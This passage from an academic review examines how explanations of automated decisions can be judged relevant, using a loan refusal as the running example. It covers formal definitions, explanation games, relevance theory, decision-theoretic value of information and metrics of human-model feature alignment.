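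One way to repair the definition is to treat the rule itself as one of the unknown facts. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) uses a similar device, an extra variable whose value determines which causal model is correct. Suppose, then, that we add a variable for whether the bank's rule requires a low-default postcode, and that explanations may mention it. Suppose also that the woman knows her finances are sound and thinks that the bank might have made a clerical error. What truly explains the refusal then varies with her knowledge just as it does in the asbestos case:

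| What she already knows | What explains the refusal |
|---|---|
| The rule, but not how the bank classifies her area | Her area is not a low-default area |
| How the bank classifies her area, but not the rule | The rule requires a postcode in a low-default area |
| Neither | Both facts together |
| Both | Nothing, because she already knows why |

Many everyday explanations do not satisfy the conditions in every context. Halpern and Pearl borrow Gärdenfors's example of Victoria, who has a tan after a holiday in the Canary Islands. The holiday would not explain the tan if it rained all week and she went to a tanning salon. If the chance that the islands were sunny is 0.9, the holiday is a partial explanation with a goodness of 0.9. Goodness is one of several measures, which can conflict. For example, oxygen is extremely likely to be present in any forest fire, but learning that it was present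 hardly makes the fire less surprising. Halpern and Pearl offer no rule for weighing probability against explanatory power.

They also point out that people can make an inexplicable event explicable by naming its unknown cause, for example by attributing it to a god. A lender can do much the same with an "internal risk score". If the model of the lending process contains a variable with that name, "your risk score was too high" can satisfy every condition, even though the applicant still doesn't know what raised the score.

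*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) extends the definition to questions with an explicit contrast, so a formal account can include both van Fraassen's alternatives and the explainee's knowledge. Finding out what the explainee knows is harder. Chajewska and Halpern assume, for simplicity, that the user has exactly the same information as the system, though they call this unrealistic. It is especially so when a system uses features that the person has never considered. If she has no concept of a feature, she cannot have a set of possibilities in which its value varies.

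### Two definitions of irrelevance

Colucci, Di Noia and colleagues (2023), in *Irrelevant Explanations*, think that relevance is too subjective to formalise, so they define irrelevance instead. They consider a deterministic system that produces a result R from an input, and they treat an explanation E as a list of true statements E₁, ..., Eₙ. A set of logical formulas, Tₑ, represents what the explainee knows. They give two definitions:

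- Irrelevance in context: E is irrelevant for R if some other input leads to a different result R′ and E would explain R′ as well.
- Irrelevance for the explainee: E is irrelevant for her if Tₑ logically implies every one of the statements E₁, ..., Eₙ.

If a classifier labels a photograph "dolphin", for example, Colucci and colleagues count "because it swims" as irrelevant in context, since sharks swim too. On that reading, an explanation avoids irrelevance only if it is false of every case with a different result, so it must guarantee the result. This test works well for the refused woman. "Your income is sufficient" is irrelevant to her refusal because it is also true of many people the bank approved, whereas "your postcode is outside our low-default areas" is true only of people the bank refused.

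In other cases the standard is too strict. Colucci and colleagues offer "because the tail fin is horizontal" as a relevant explanation of the dolphin label. But whales have horizontal tail fins too, so if the classifier also has a label for whales, this explanation is as irrelevant under the definition as "because it swims". It is a good answer only to someone who asks why the animal is not a shark. The definition would need van Fraassen's contrast class to allow for that question, by limiting R′ to results the explainee has in mind. The definition also rules out "your postcode is in a low-default area" as an explanation of an approval, because the bank refuses people in those areas if their income is insufficient and their debt is high. But the applicant would not have got her loan without that postcode.

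The definition is too lenient to exclude one of Colucci and colleagues' own examples. They say that no customer wants to hear "the risk associated with your loan is too high", because this is true of every rejected request. But the definition counts an explanation as irrelevant only if it would also explain a different result, and a risk that is too high does not explain an approval. Comparing refusals with other refusals would exclude this example, but also far too many others, such as the postcode explanation, which applies to everyone else the bank refused for living outside the low-default areas.

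Irrelevance to the explainee explains the example better. A customer who knows that the bank refused her a loan, and that banks refuse loans they consider too risky, can already infer that the bank considered hers too risky.

That definition has a different problem. It treats people as knowing everything that follows from what they know. A proof of a theorem in arithmetic would be irrelevant to anyone who knows the axioms, however surprising the theorem, because the theorem follows from them. Similarly, suppose the bank sent the woman a copy of her file and its complete rule, with hundreds of conditions. The refusal and every step leading to it would follow from what she had read, so any further explanation would count as irrelevant.

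Halpern faces the same problem with causal models, since mathematical facts are true in all of them and so no one can learn anything new from these facts. He solves it by letting a person consider impossible situations. For example, someone may ask why 4373 is the sum of two squares. By Fermat's two-squares theorem, an odd prime is the sum of two squares exactly when it leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4. The person may know this theorem and know that 4373 leaves a remainder of 1, but not know that 4373 is prime. Halpern represents this person's knowledge with some models in which 4373 is prime and others in which it isn't. The fact that 4373 is a prime with remainder 1 then counts as a nontrivial explanation, even though the person already knew the remainder. The same approach would work for the applicant who has the bank's complete rule, but someone would have to specify which consequences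 she hasn't worked out, and this can't be derived from logic.

Colucci and colleagues apply their definitions in a tool that describes what a group of items has in common. The tool can leave out a release date that every contract in a dataset shares. For a doctor, it can also leave out the statement that two antibiotics treat bacterial infections. To do this, it only has to check whether the statement appears in a medical knowledge base, so in practice it doesn't have to assume that doctors draw every logical conclusion from what they know.

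Their verdict on "You did not get the loan because you are over 40 years old" shows a further weakness. They call this explanation irrelevant because the customer knows his age. But he may not have known that his age counted against him, and the word "because" tells him that. Reducing the explanation to "you are over 40" loses this information. The bank would have to add that it considers customers over 40 to be high risks, as Colucci and colleagues recommend. The literal reading of EX4 has the same fault, since it tests only whether the person knows the fact, not whether she knows how it is connected to the result.

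Finally, Tₑ represents knowledge, so it is not meant to include false beliefs. If we add the woman's belief that the bank approves everyone with sufficient income or low debt, Tₑ contradicts the refusal, which she also knows about. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so every explanation would be irrelevant to her. Gärdenfors's contraction avoids this by temporarily removing the refusal from her beliefs, but it does not identify which belief misled her.

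### Incomplete and mistaken views of the model

Asher and colleagues define a relevant explanation by the error it corrects. Suppose a bank refuses a woman, and she asks why because her beliefs about its model did not lead her to expect a refusal. Either she overlooks features that the model takes into account, or she is mistaken about the features she does consider. They call this her conundrum, and the explanation is a set of counterfactuals that resolves it. Some research on automated planning similarly aims to repair a person's model of the planner.

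Write her case as (a, b), where a contains her values for the features that she thinks the model considers and b contains her values for all the others. The model refuses (a, b). Asher and colleagues set three conditions:

- Incompleteness: if she thinks that changing b could never change the result, the explanation must include a case (a, b′) that the model approves.
- Mistake: if she is mistaken about the features she considers, it must include a case (a′, b) that the model approves.
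- Bias: for every prejudicial factor, such as race or sex, it must include an approved case that has the favoured value of that factor.

They call a set of counterfactuals "fair and adequate" if it satisfies these conditions using only cases within a certain distance of hers. For yes/no features, the distance is the number of features that differ. They limit the distance because a counterfactual that changes too much about her effectively describes someone else.

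In the loan example, a is her sufficient income and low debt, and b is her postcode. With the same a, she would be approved only if she lived in a low-default area, so the incompleteness condition selects the counterfactual she needs. It excludes "if you had lived in a low-default area and had high debt", which would also have led to approval but needlessly changes a feature she was right about. The mistake condition covers an applicant who earns €50,000 and wrongly thinks this is enough. Telling her that the bank would have approved her at €100,000 corrects her view of the threshold.

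The account does less well with people who predict the result correctly for the wrong reason. Suppose the refused woman's neighbour, who has sufficient income but high debt, is also refused. She thinks that the bank requires both sufficient income and low debt, so the refusal does not surprise her. According to Asher and colleagues, someone whose beliefs predict the result already has an answer to her why-question, and whether her reasons match the bank's is a different question. But the neighbour's answer is wrong, and she may spend years paying off her debt before she applies again. It would help her to know that the bank would have refused her even with low debt. Their explanation cannot include this counterfactual, because all of its counterfactuals must end in approval.

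### True explanations that hide a bias

Asher and colleagues added the bias condition because a counterfactual can be true and correct a mistake but still hide something worse. This can happen when a decision is overdetermined, by which they mean that at least two different minimal changes would each have reversed it.

Only a different postcode would have reversed the woman's refusal, so it is not overdetermined. But suppose the bank adds an exception and approves anyone who earns over €100,000, wherever they live. Either a low-default postcode or an income above that threshold would now have led to approval. The bank can write "if you had earned over €100,000, we would have approved your loan" and not mention her postcode. This statement is faithful to the model and new to her. If the town is so segregated that postcodes reveal ethnic group, the statement also hides the fact that a white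 applicant with her finances would have got the loan.

Everything the bank's letter says about the model is true. Most methods for generating counterfactuals look for the smallest change or the easiest one to describe, so a bank could produce such a letter without intending to hide anything. Under the bias condition, the bank would also have to disclose that she would have been approved at her current income if she were white.

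Someone still has to decide which factors are prejudicial, because the condition applies only to factors listed as such. Asher and colleagues allow for factors that the model never receives as inputs, if these are implicitly definable. This means that some combination of the inputs identifies exactly the people who have the factor, as postcode does in the segregated town. In a real town the match would be imperfect, so their exact definition would not apply.

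### The explanation game

A bank with something to hide will not volunteer the right counterfactual, so Asher and colleagues also study how quickly an applicant could extract it. They treat the exchange as a game in which only the bank can see how the model behaves. The applicant wins when she has found the counterfactuals that resolve her conundrum and reveal any bias. She can always win eventually, but how long it takes depends on what she is allowed to ask.

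In the restriction game she can only ask for another counterfactual. The bank chooses which one to provide and can leave the useful ones until last. In the worst case she has to go through every possible change within the distance limit, and the number of these grows exponentially. With 20 yes/no features and no limit, there are over a million combinations of changes.

In the forcing game, she can also direct the search by asking about a particular change, such as "What if I had lived in the next street?", and the bank must tell her the result. Asher and colleagues prove that finding her winning strategy is complete for a class of problems called polynomial local search. In these problems, it is easy to check whether a small change improves the current solution, but it may take a very large number of improvements to reach a solution that no small change can improve. They conclude that getting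 an appropriate explanation remains computationally difficult.

The challenge game is much faster. The applicant names some of her features and claims that they should have been enough for approval, and the bank must correct or complete her claim. For example, she says "my income is sufficient and my debt is low, so you should have approved me", and the bank must reply that these would be enough if she also lived in a low-default area. The number of exchanges grows only in proportion to the number of counterfactuals she needs, regardless of how many features the model has.

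The challenge game is fast largely because its rules oblige the bank to find the flaw in the applicant's claim and report it honestly. The other two games assume that the bank won't cooperate in this way. A regulator could impose such a duty, but would then have to check that the bank's replies were complete. Still, a challenge is a useful kind of question. The applicant doesn't need to guess which of the bank's features she has overlooked, and the bank doesn't need a theory of her beliefs, because her claim shows what she thinks the model considers. Asher and colleagues leave the discovery of an explainee's conundrum to future work, but where challenges are possible, much of that discovery happens in the exchange itself. However, a challenge requires someone who thinks the decision was wrong. The neighbour with high debt believes that she knows why the bank refused her, so she has no reason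 to challenge the decision.

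## Relevance to what the explainee has to decide

The neighbour with high debt has no question for the bank, but she must decide whether to pay off her debt, and her mistaken view of the bank's rule will lead her to decide badly. Several theories start from consequences like this and count information as relevant if it helps people reach worthwhile conclusions or choose better actions.

### More effect for less effort

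The linguist Deirdre Wilson and the anthropologist Dan Sperber developed relevance theory to explain how people understand one another. In *Relevance Theory*, Wilson and Sperber (2004) call an input relevant to someone if processing it against the background of what that person already assumes produces a positive cognitive effect. A positive cognitive effect is a worthwhile difference to the person's picture of the world, such as an answer to a question or the correction of a mistake. The most important kind of cognitive effect is a conclusion that follows from the input and the background together. If the refused woman knows that other lenders ignore postcodes, "your postcode was the reason" lets her conclude that she should apply elsewhere. Wilson and Sperber count false conclusions as cognitive effects, but not as positive ones.

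*Relevance Theory* (2020), a later introduction with the same title, states that, other things being equal, an input is more relevant the greater its positive effects and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. A direct answer from the bank is therefore more relevant to the woman than a technical report from which she could work out the same thing.

These rules rank some pairs of inputs but don't give them numerical scores. Each rule applies only when the inputs are equal in the other respect, and the theory doesn't say how to weigh effect against effort. The bank's complete rule, with all its conditions, would teach the woman more than a single sentence about her postcode would, but it would take her much longer to read, so neither ranking rule determines which is more relevant to her. To assign scores, someone has to decide how much each conclusion is worth to her, and one way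 is to look at what she will do with it.

### Explanation as useful communication

In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) connect an explanation's relevance to what the explainee has to decide. They build on rational speech act models, which linguists and psychologists use to model a conversation as two people reasoning about each other. The explainer is the speaker and the explainee is the listener.

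As in Halpern and Pearl's definition, a situation consists of a causal model M and a context u. The listener already knows the fact they want explained, and has a prior that assigns a probability to every situation (M, u) that fits what they know. The message "FACT because X = x" is true in a situation if X = x is an actual cause of the fact there, under any standard definition of a cause.

The listener also has a decision problem, with a set of actions and a reward R(a, M, u) for taking action a in each situation. The model then has four steps, where ∝ means "is proportional to".

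1. A literal listener believes the message m, rules out every situation in which it is false, and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. The listener then tends to choose the action with the highest expected reward. π_L0(a | m) is the probability of choosing a.
2. The speaker knows the actual situation and works out what reward the listener would get there after hearing m: U_S(m, M, u) = Σ π_L0(a | m) R(a, M, u).
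3. The speaker favours messages with a high reward and a low cost of producing and processing them: P_S(m | M, u) ∝ exp(β [U_S(m, M, u) − Cost(m)]). The larger β is, the more reliably the speaker picks the best message.
4. A pragmatic listener reasons backwards from the speaker's choice, and gives more weight to situations in which the speaker would have been likely to send m: P_L(M, u | m) ∝ Prior(M, u) P_S(m | M, u).

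The goodness of an explanation is the difference it makes to the listener's reward:

Goodness(m, M, u) = Σ π_L(a | m) R(a, M, u) − Σ π_Prior(a | m) R(a, M, u)

Both sums run over the available actions. π_L describes the pragmatic listener's choices after hearing m, and π_Prior describes those of someone who relies on the prior alone. The rewards are those of the actual situation, so making the listener optimistic does not by itself increase goodness. If goodness is negative, the speaker would have done better to say nothing.

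This account avoids two problems with earlier definitions. Harding and colleagues require a cause, which excludes the bank manager's birthday. They also drop Halpern and Pearl's condition EX4, so "because of your postcode" can be an explanation even for a woman who knows her postcode. On their reading, the word "because" adds information by ruling out every situation in which her postcode made no difference.

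### What a letter is worth

Suppose a loan is worth 10 to the refused woman. She can try to earn more and reapply to the same bank, which costs 3 and cannot succeed, or apply elsewhere, which costs 2 and succeeds with probability 0.8. She believes the probability of success is 0.6 if she reapplies and 0.3 if she applies elsewhere.

| Action | Chance she believes | Value she expects | True chance | True expected value |
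|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earn more and reapply | 0.6 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Apply elsewhere | 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 | 6 |

Without an explanation, she tries to earn more, and her true expected value is −3. If the explanation "your postcode was the reason" corrects both beliefs, she applies elsewhere and her expected value is 6. The explanation's goodness is 6 − (−3) = 9. The plausible but false explanation that her income fell just short scores 0, because it doesn't change her plan.

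"More income would not help" also scores 9, although it doesn't name any feature that the refusal depended on. Goodness measures how much a message improves her choice, whether or not it answers her question, and correcting her belief about earning more is enough to improve it. Applying elsewhere then looks like her best option, even though she wrongly gives it a chance of 0.3. Harding and colleagues could deny that this statement is an explanation, since it cites no cause. But then the causal requirement, rather than usefulness, separates the two statements.

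The tie between the two statements depends on her other beliefs. If the news about income also made her think that other lenders had less than a 0.2 chance of accepting her, she would give up. Her expected value would be 0, and the statement would score only 3.

An explanation's score also depends on which actions we list. Suppose she could complain to a regulator about the use of postcodes, at a cost of 1 and with a 0.9 chance of getting the loan, but would think of this only if she knew her postcode was the reason. Naming the postcode would then raise her expected value to 8 and score 11, while the statement about income would score 9. A bank that left complaints off its list of her options would undervalue the only explanation that could lead her to complain.

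### Explanatory virtues as by-products

Philosophers have listed virtues that make one explanation better than another, such as serving the listener's interests, containing new information, avoiding needless detail and having the right level of generality. Harding and colleagues aim to derive these virtues from usefulness instead of writing them into the definition.

In the main example, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob lives nearby in another thatched house and wonders whether to replace his roof. He considers four possibilities equally likely: such fires require thatch alone, drought alone, both together, or either one. In fact they require both. The explanations "because the roof was thatched" and "because there was a drought" each rule out one possibility, so they are equally informative, but Bob's decision depends only on whether thatch is a cause. Replacing the roof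 is worth 0 to him. Keeping it is worth −1 if thatch is a cause and +1 if it isn't.

These numbers make citing the thatch the better explanation only if Bob sometimes chooses the worse action, and does so less often when the difference in expected value between the two actions is large. The expected value of keeping the roof is −1/2 before Bob hears anything, −1/3 after he hears about the drought and −1 after he hears about the thatch. A listener who always chose the best action would replace the roof in all three cases, so neither explanation would be worth anything to him. Harding and colleagues use a formula for choices that allows for such mistakes, but they say most of their examples assume perfect choices.

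The preference for new information follows more easily, because repeating a known cause rarely changes what anyone does. The model also predicts an exception. Suppose Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot the week before, and asks Alice why Charlie is cross. If Alice answers "Because you were late", she cites a cause Bob already knew about. But she would have mentioned the birthday if it had mattered, so Bob learns that he need not apologise for it. Similarly, if the bank's letter mentions only the postcode, the woman can infer that her finances were acceptable, provided she trusts the bank to mention any problem with them.

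Speakers simplify because messages carry a penalty. If two roommates drank Bob's milk, naming both is more useful, but a speaker will name only one if the penalty for the longer answer is too high. This penalty affects only the speaker's choice of message, and the goodness formula does not subtract it. A hundred-page rulebook that sent the woman to the right lender could therefore score as highly as a single sentence, whereas Wilson and Sperber would call the rulebook less relevant.

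How general an explanation should be depends on what the listener will infer from it. When a pigeon that pecks at anything red pecks at a scarlet target, "because it is scarlet" is a true explanation, but someone buying more targets would wrongly conclude that crimson ones won't work. Similarly, if the bank named the woman's exact postcode instead of saying that it lay outside the low-default areas, she might think that moving to the next street would be enough.

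All of these derivations allow the listener to be unsure how the variables are related, but assume that every situation the listener considers contains the same variables. Harding and colleagues acknowledge that explanations are often most useful when they introduce a variable the listener had never considered, but leave such cases to future work. The model therefore doesn't yet cover a bank that uses a feature the applicant has no concept of.

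### Choosing the comparison

Decision theory can also guide feature attributions, which normally take no account of who is asking. Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, argues that the best explanation depends on who wants it and why. He presents this as a pragmatic position between two views he rejects, that an explanation's quality is independent of context and that all explanations are equally good. For example, an applicant who suspects bias has to decide whether to sue, while another may be choosing between more education, a higher income and a better credit record.

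Watson's method lets the person asking choose the cases with which the model's output is compared. He calls a comparison case relevant if it meets three conditions:

- its output is one of the outcomes that the person wants to contrast with their own;
- the features that the person wants to hold fixed have values from a distribution chosen for them;
- the remaining features vary in a specified way, which may depend on the fixed ones.

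The method then calculates Shapley values against these cases only. If the refused woman asks why she was not among the approved applicants, the comparison cases all have an output of 1. Her postcode scores −1 instead of −0.46, and her income and debt score 0. For someone with an average credit score who asks why it wasn't better, ordinary SHAP values would add up to 0, because they explain only the difference from the average.

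Choosing a comparison still requires some idea of what matters. Suppose the woman assumes her postcode is irrelevant and asks to be compared with approved applicants who share it. There are none, so the method has nothing to average. That fact would answer her question, but only if the bank reported it instead of quietly widening the comparison.

Watson and the philosopher Luciano Floridi had earlier developed an idealised explanation game in which the players cooperate, unlike those in Asher and colleagues' games. Over several rounds of questions and answers, they look for explanations that are accurate, simple and relevant to the explainee's beliefs and aims. The result is a set of best compromises, explanations that cannot be improved in one of these respects without getting worse in another. The bank's complete rule and the single sentence about the postcode could both belong to this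 set, which agrees with the conclusion from relevance theory that neither is simply better.

### The value of information

Economists value information by how much it would improve the decisions of someone who used it perfectly. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply this standard to explanations. Their running example is a doctor who decides whether to order a biopsy after seeing a patient's X-ray, an AI's risk score and an explanation of that score.

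Let R(V) be the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees information V, knows exactly how it relates to the truth, and always chooses the best action. The value of V is R(V) − R(∅), where ∅ stands for no information about the individual case. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation is worth nothing to an ideal decision-maker who already has the features and the prediction:

R(features, prediction, explanation) = R(features, prediction)

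The proof relies on the fact that methods such as SHAP calculate the explanation from the features and the prediction, so it can't contain any further information about the disease. Anyone who expects such an explanation to help a doctor is therefore assuming that the doctor doesn't make perfect use of the X-ray. To measure how much help is possible, Guo and colleagues define three quantities:

- The theoretic value is R(features) − R(∅), the most that anyone could gain from information about the individual case.
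- The human-complementary value is R(features) − R(human decisions), the part of that gain that people's own decisions do not yet capture.
- The behavioural value is the change in people's actual performance when they receive the explanation.

The theoretic value depends only on the task, so it is the same for every explanation. If it is small, researchers can tell before running an experiment that no explanation will improve decisions much.

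The refused woman differs from the doctor because she doesn't know the bank's rule, whereas an ideal decision-maker knows how the features relate to the outcomes. Even with all her own details, she can still learn something from the explanation. The proof therefore doesn't show that explanations are redundant for people who want to know how a system works.

In a related paper, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure what a piece of information V would add to a person's existing decisions D:

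R(D, V) − R(D)

If the person has already taken V into account, this difference is close to zero, even if V is highly predictive. The paper also adapts SHAP so that each feature's score measures how much it contributes to this added value rather than to the prediction. In an experiment on house prices, people improved their guesses more when they saw the adapted scores alongside ordinary SHAP scores than when they saw ordinary SHAP scores alone.

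Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) extend this idea in *ComplLLM* by training a language model to pick out findings in a text that an existing recommendation doesn't already reflect. From a radiology report, for example, it might select an enlarged heart outline, which would add useful information to an image model's risk score. They describe this as changing the role of explanation from justifying a recommendation to pointing out what else the decision-maker should consider.

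Such findings may be what a doctor needs, but they do not explain the risk score. The training favors findings that add to the model's output, so they need not be relevant to the model. Similarly, the refused woman's record of never missing a payment could help her persuade another lender, but it is not why this bank refused her.

### False but useful explanations

Suppose the bank writes, falsely, that it never lends to people in the woman's profession. She concludes that more income would not help and applies elsewhere, so this explanation scores 9, the same as the true explanation. Harding and colleagues' formula for the speaker does not require a message to be true.

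The letter leads her to a false conclusion, but also to the true conclusion that she should apply elsewhere. Wilson and Sperber can object that the false conclusion is not a positive effect, but their theory has no way to subtract it from the true one.

A defender of the decision-based view could also count later decisions. Harding and colleagues allow for several decision problems, weighted by how likely the listener is to face each. The false letter helps with this loan, but it might later lead the woman to change her profession or keep her from complaining about the postcode rule. The truth will probably be more useful over many decisions, but whether it is for her depends on which ones she faces.

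Another defence relies on the pragmatic listener, who asks why the speaker chose a message and need not believe it. If the woman knew that the bank chose its words only to improve her decisions, she could treat the letter as advice to apply elsewhere and ignore its claim about her profession. Most applicants have no reason to think that a bank writes to them for that purpose alone.

The value of information gives a more general reply. Guo and colleagues, in their paper on complementary information, note that an ideal decision-maker never does better with false information than with true information. False information can be just as useful, as it is here, but it can be more useful only if the person uses the true information poorly, as real people often do. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, which Guo and colleagues reanalysed in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, even randomly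 highlighted words raised people's accuracy by about 7 percentage points, compared with 10 for highlights from a real attribution method.

The simplest repair is to require that explanations be true, and to use goodness only to rank the true ones. Watson and Floridi's game offers weaker protection, because it scores accuracy separately but lets the players trade some of it for relevance. Requiring truth rules out the letter about her profession but not "more income would not help", which is true.

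### Listeners with odd beliefs

Another refused applicant has the same options, but she expects no benefit from earning more and is about to apply elsewhere. She also believes, wrongly, that all lenders share a list of forbidden postcodes. When the bank tells her that her postcode was the reason, she gives up. Her expected value falls from 6 to 0, so the explanation has a goodness of −6, even though it is true and names the deciding feature.

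Harding and colleagues accept results of this kind, saying that the best explanation may lack some of the usual virtues when listeners have "weird" priors or goals. A helpful bank could also tell the applicant that other lenders ignore postcodes. She would then apply elsewhere, and the longer explanation would score 0. Silence would also score 0, although only the explanation tells her why the bank refused her.

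One can also judge the information by what an ideal recipient would do with it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) considers a decision-maker who knows how the truth, their own information and the AI's output are related, and makes the best use of all of this. Access to the AI cannot make this person's decisions worse. By that standard, the loss of 6 comes from the applicant's false belief about lenders, not from a fault in the explanation.

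The explanation still counts as good under this standard, but the standard doesn't help the bank write the letter because it doesn't show that the short version will mislead this reader. An ideal recipient's gain shows how useful the information could be, but the bank has to look at the reader's own gain to see whether this wording works for her. When the two gains differ, the explainer should look for the belief that causes the difference. Here, one added sentence is enough to correct that belief.

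### Wanting to understand with nothing to decide

Suppose the first woman now has a loan from another lender but still wants to know why the bank refused her. If she has nothing left to decide, no explanation can improve her choices, so the true reason scores 0, just as the manager's birthday does.

Harding and colleagues reply that decision problems can be very abstract. They use what they call a manipulation game when the speaker doesn't know what the listener will do with an answer. The listener names one variable, which is scored by how probable it is that changing it would change the fact in question, across all the circumstances that might have arisen. If all eight combinations of the bank's three features are equally common, the postcode scores 3/4, because it matters whenever the applicant has sufficient income or low debt. Income and debt score 1/4 each. "Your postcode was the reason"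 points the woman to the best choice, while "More income would not help" might lead her to choose debt. The game therefore distinguishes two statements that her loan decision could not.

The game also fits evidence that people tend to cite the rarer cause when an event requires two. If a fire needs both thatch and drought, and drought is common, then changing the thatch would make a difference more often than changing the weather.

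However, the score does not depend on what happened in the particular case. Suppose the bank refused an applicant from a low-default area because of her insufficient income and high debt. Her postcode did not cause the refusal, but it still scores 3/4 in the game, while the features that did cause it score 1/4. The game therefore rewards understanding the bank's rule more than understanding this refusal. Harding and colleagues mention a related psychological model that accounts for the actual circumstances, which might be a better guide for someone asking about her own case.

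They also consider people who look for explanations on their own, such as a scientist analysing an experiment. On their view, this person is trying to become able to answer a why-question that a hypothetical listener with similar goals might ask. This fits the theory, but it makes the value of a private discovery depend on a conversation that may never happen.

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues instead treat reporting a belief as the action. A proper scoring rule rewards people for the accuracy of the probabilities they report, and they can't expect to gain by misreporting what they believe. One such rule adds up the squared errors, so lower totals are better. Suppose the woman's postcode decided her case, but she gives probabilities of 0.6 to income, 0.3 to debt and 0.1 to postcode. Her total error is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.81 = 1.26. If she learns only that it was not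 her income, her probabilities for debt and postcode become 0.75 and 0.25, and her error falls slightly to 1.125. If she learns that it was her postcode, her error falls to 0.

This captures the value of understanding better than the loan decision did, and we don't have to imagine a plan of action. But someone has to choose which beliefs to score. If the rule scored her beliefs about when the bank was founded, the founding date would become the most relevant thing the bank could tell her. The score is about the bank's refusal only because we chose beliefs that correspond to her question, so the explainer still has to find out what she is asking before calculating an answer's value.

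## Measuring the gap between the system's features and the person's

To choose what to tell someone, an explainer also needs to know how that person's view of the decision differs from the system's. The two views can differ in four ways, and each needs a different remedy.

- They weight the same feature differently. The neighbour with high debt thinks that her debt settled her case. The bank considers debt too, but a sufficient income makes up for it. She needs to know how much debt counts.
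- The system uses a feature that the person does not consider relevant, as with the refused woman's postcode. She knows what a postcode is and only needs to hear that it mattered.
- Only the person can observe the feature. The woman knows that she has not missed a payment in ten years, but the model has no input for this. Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, mention a similar concern among doctors, that an accurate assessment may require information that is not in the image. Explaining the model cannot fill this gap, because the missing information has to go to the system.
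- The person has no concept for the feature. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, give the example of the word "intraepithelial", which a doctor may need and a patient may not understand at all. Someone would have to teach the patient the concept before using it in an explanation.

### Five scores for one disagreement

The simplest way to measure a mismatch is to compare two lists. Let A be the set of features that the model used and B the set that the person considers relevant. Their overlap, or intersection over union, is

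|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap between the system's features and the person's is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The refused woman's set contains income and debt. The only minimal sufficient reason for her refusal is her postcode, so the overlap for this refusal is 0. The bank's rule as a whole uses all three features, two of which are in her set, so the overlap for the rule is 2/3. An overlap score therefore means little unless we know whether it covers a single decision or the whole rule. The score also depends on what counts as using a feature. If a non-zero Shapley value is enough, the model used all three features to refuse her, and the overlap for the refusal rises to 2/3.

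Overlap also ignores how the features combine. The neighbour thinks the bank requires both sufficient income and low debt. Her overlap with the rule is 2/3, the same as the refused woman's, although the neighbour has made an additional mistake.

For images, researchers often ask people to outline the region that matters, such as the dog in a photograph of a husky. This outline is known as a mask. A saliency map has no sharp edge, so calculating its intersection over union with a mask requires a cut-off for what counts as highlighted. Baniecki and colleagues use two measures that avoid this choice:

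- Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total importance that lies inside the mask.
- Rank accuracy is the share of the k most important pixels that lie inside the mask, where k is the number of pixels in the mask.

If a map of the snow-based husky classifier puts 90% of its importance on the snow, the map's mass accuracy against a mask of the dog is at most 0.1.

Both measures also work for the loan if we treat income and debt as the woman's mask and the sizes of the Shapley values as importance. Income and debt have values of 1/24 each and the postcode has 11/24, so the mass accuracy is 2/13, or about 0.15. For rank accuracy, k is 2 because the mask contains two features. The postcode takes one of the top two places, and income and debt tie for the other, so the rank accuracy is 1/2. We could also correlate her weights with the model's. If she gives income and debt weights of 1 each and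 the postcode 0, the correlation is −1, the lowest possible.

| Measure | The refused woman's score |
|---|---|
| Overlap with the minimal sufficient reason for her refusal | 0 |
| Overlap with the features in the whole rule | 0.67 |
| Mass accuracy | 0.15 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.5 |
| Correlation of weights | −1 |

The woman and the bank are the same in every row. Rank accuracy looks fairly high only because two of the three features are in her mask, so at least one of them must rank in the top two.

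### Importance alignment

Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?*, used correlations to measure what they call importance alignment. They studied eight language models that judge whether one passage implies another, contradicts it or does neither. People had written test sentences to fool a model, and explained why the correct label applied and why the model might have got it wrong.

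Prasad and colleagues used each explanation to score how much people expected each word of the input to matter. They did this in three ways: checking whether the word also appeared in the explanation, training a second model that read the explanation, and having three of the researchers mark the words that the explanation's writer seemed to consider important. They scored each word's importance to the model with integrated gradients, an attribution method that tracks how the output responds as the input changes gradually from a blank one to the real one. They then correlated the two sets of scores and subtracted the correlation they got with an explanation written for a different example, to remove agreement that arises only because some words always score highly.

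On 60 examples that every model got wrong, alignment with the researchers' markings ranged from 0.04 for a model that ignores word order to 0.39 for BERT-base, a fairly small language model. For three language models, the larger version had lower alignment than the smaller one. Excluding the model that ignores word order, alignment had no significant relationship with accuracy on this task, so higher accuracy was not a reliable sign that a model worked as people expected.

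These numbers are less precise than they look. The three ways of estimating people's expectations correlated with one another at only 0.11 to 0.24. Prasad and colleagues also used only the size of each attribution, not its sign. So if a person thinks a word pushed the model towards the right answer when it actually pushed the model away, the two can still appear to agree.

### Whether a concept means the same to both

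All of these scores assume that the person and the system describe the case in the same terms. That assumption is safe for the bank, whose form has a box labelled "postcode". But the internal variables of a neural network have no labels, so someone has to decide that one of them stands for "red" or "wheel". Marconato and colleagues set out when a person can safely give such a variable the name of a human concept.

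They ask us to imagine that the person has a knob for each of their concepts and can watch the machine's variables while turning it. The names transfer if the person can work out which variable goes with which knob. Let H be the person's concepts and M the machine's variables. M is aligned with H if each variable that is supposed to be interpretable can be written as

Mⱼ = μⱼ(H_π(j), Nⱼ)

where π(j) picks out the one concept that goes with variable j, μⱼ is a function and Nⱼ is random noise. Every concept in H needs at least one such variable, and two conditions must hold:

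- D1: as long as that concept stays fixed, Mⱼ does not change when the other concepts do.
- D2: turning the concept's knob up always moves Mⱼ in the same direction on average.

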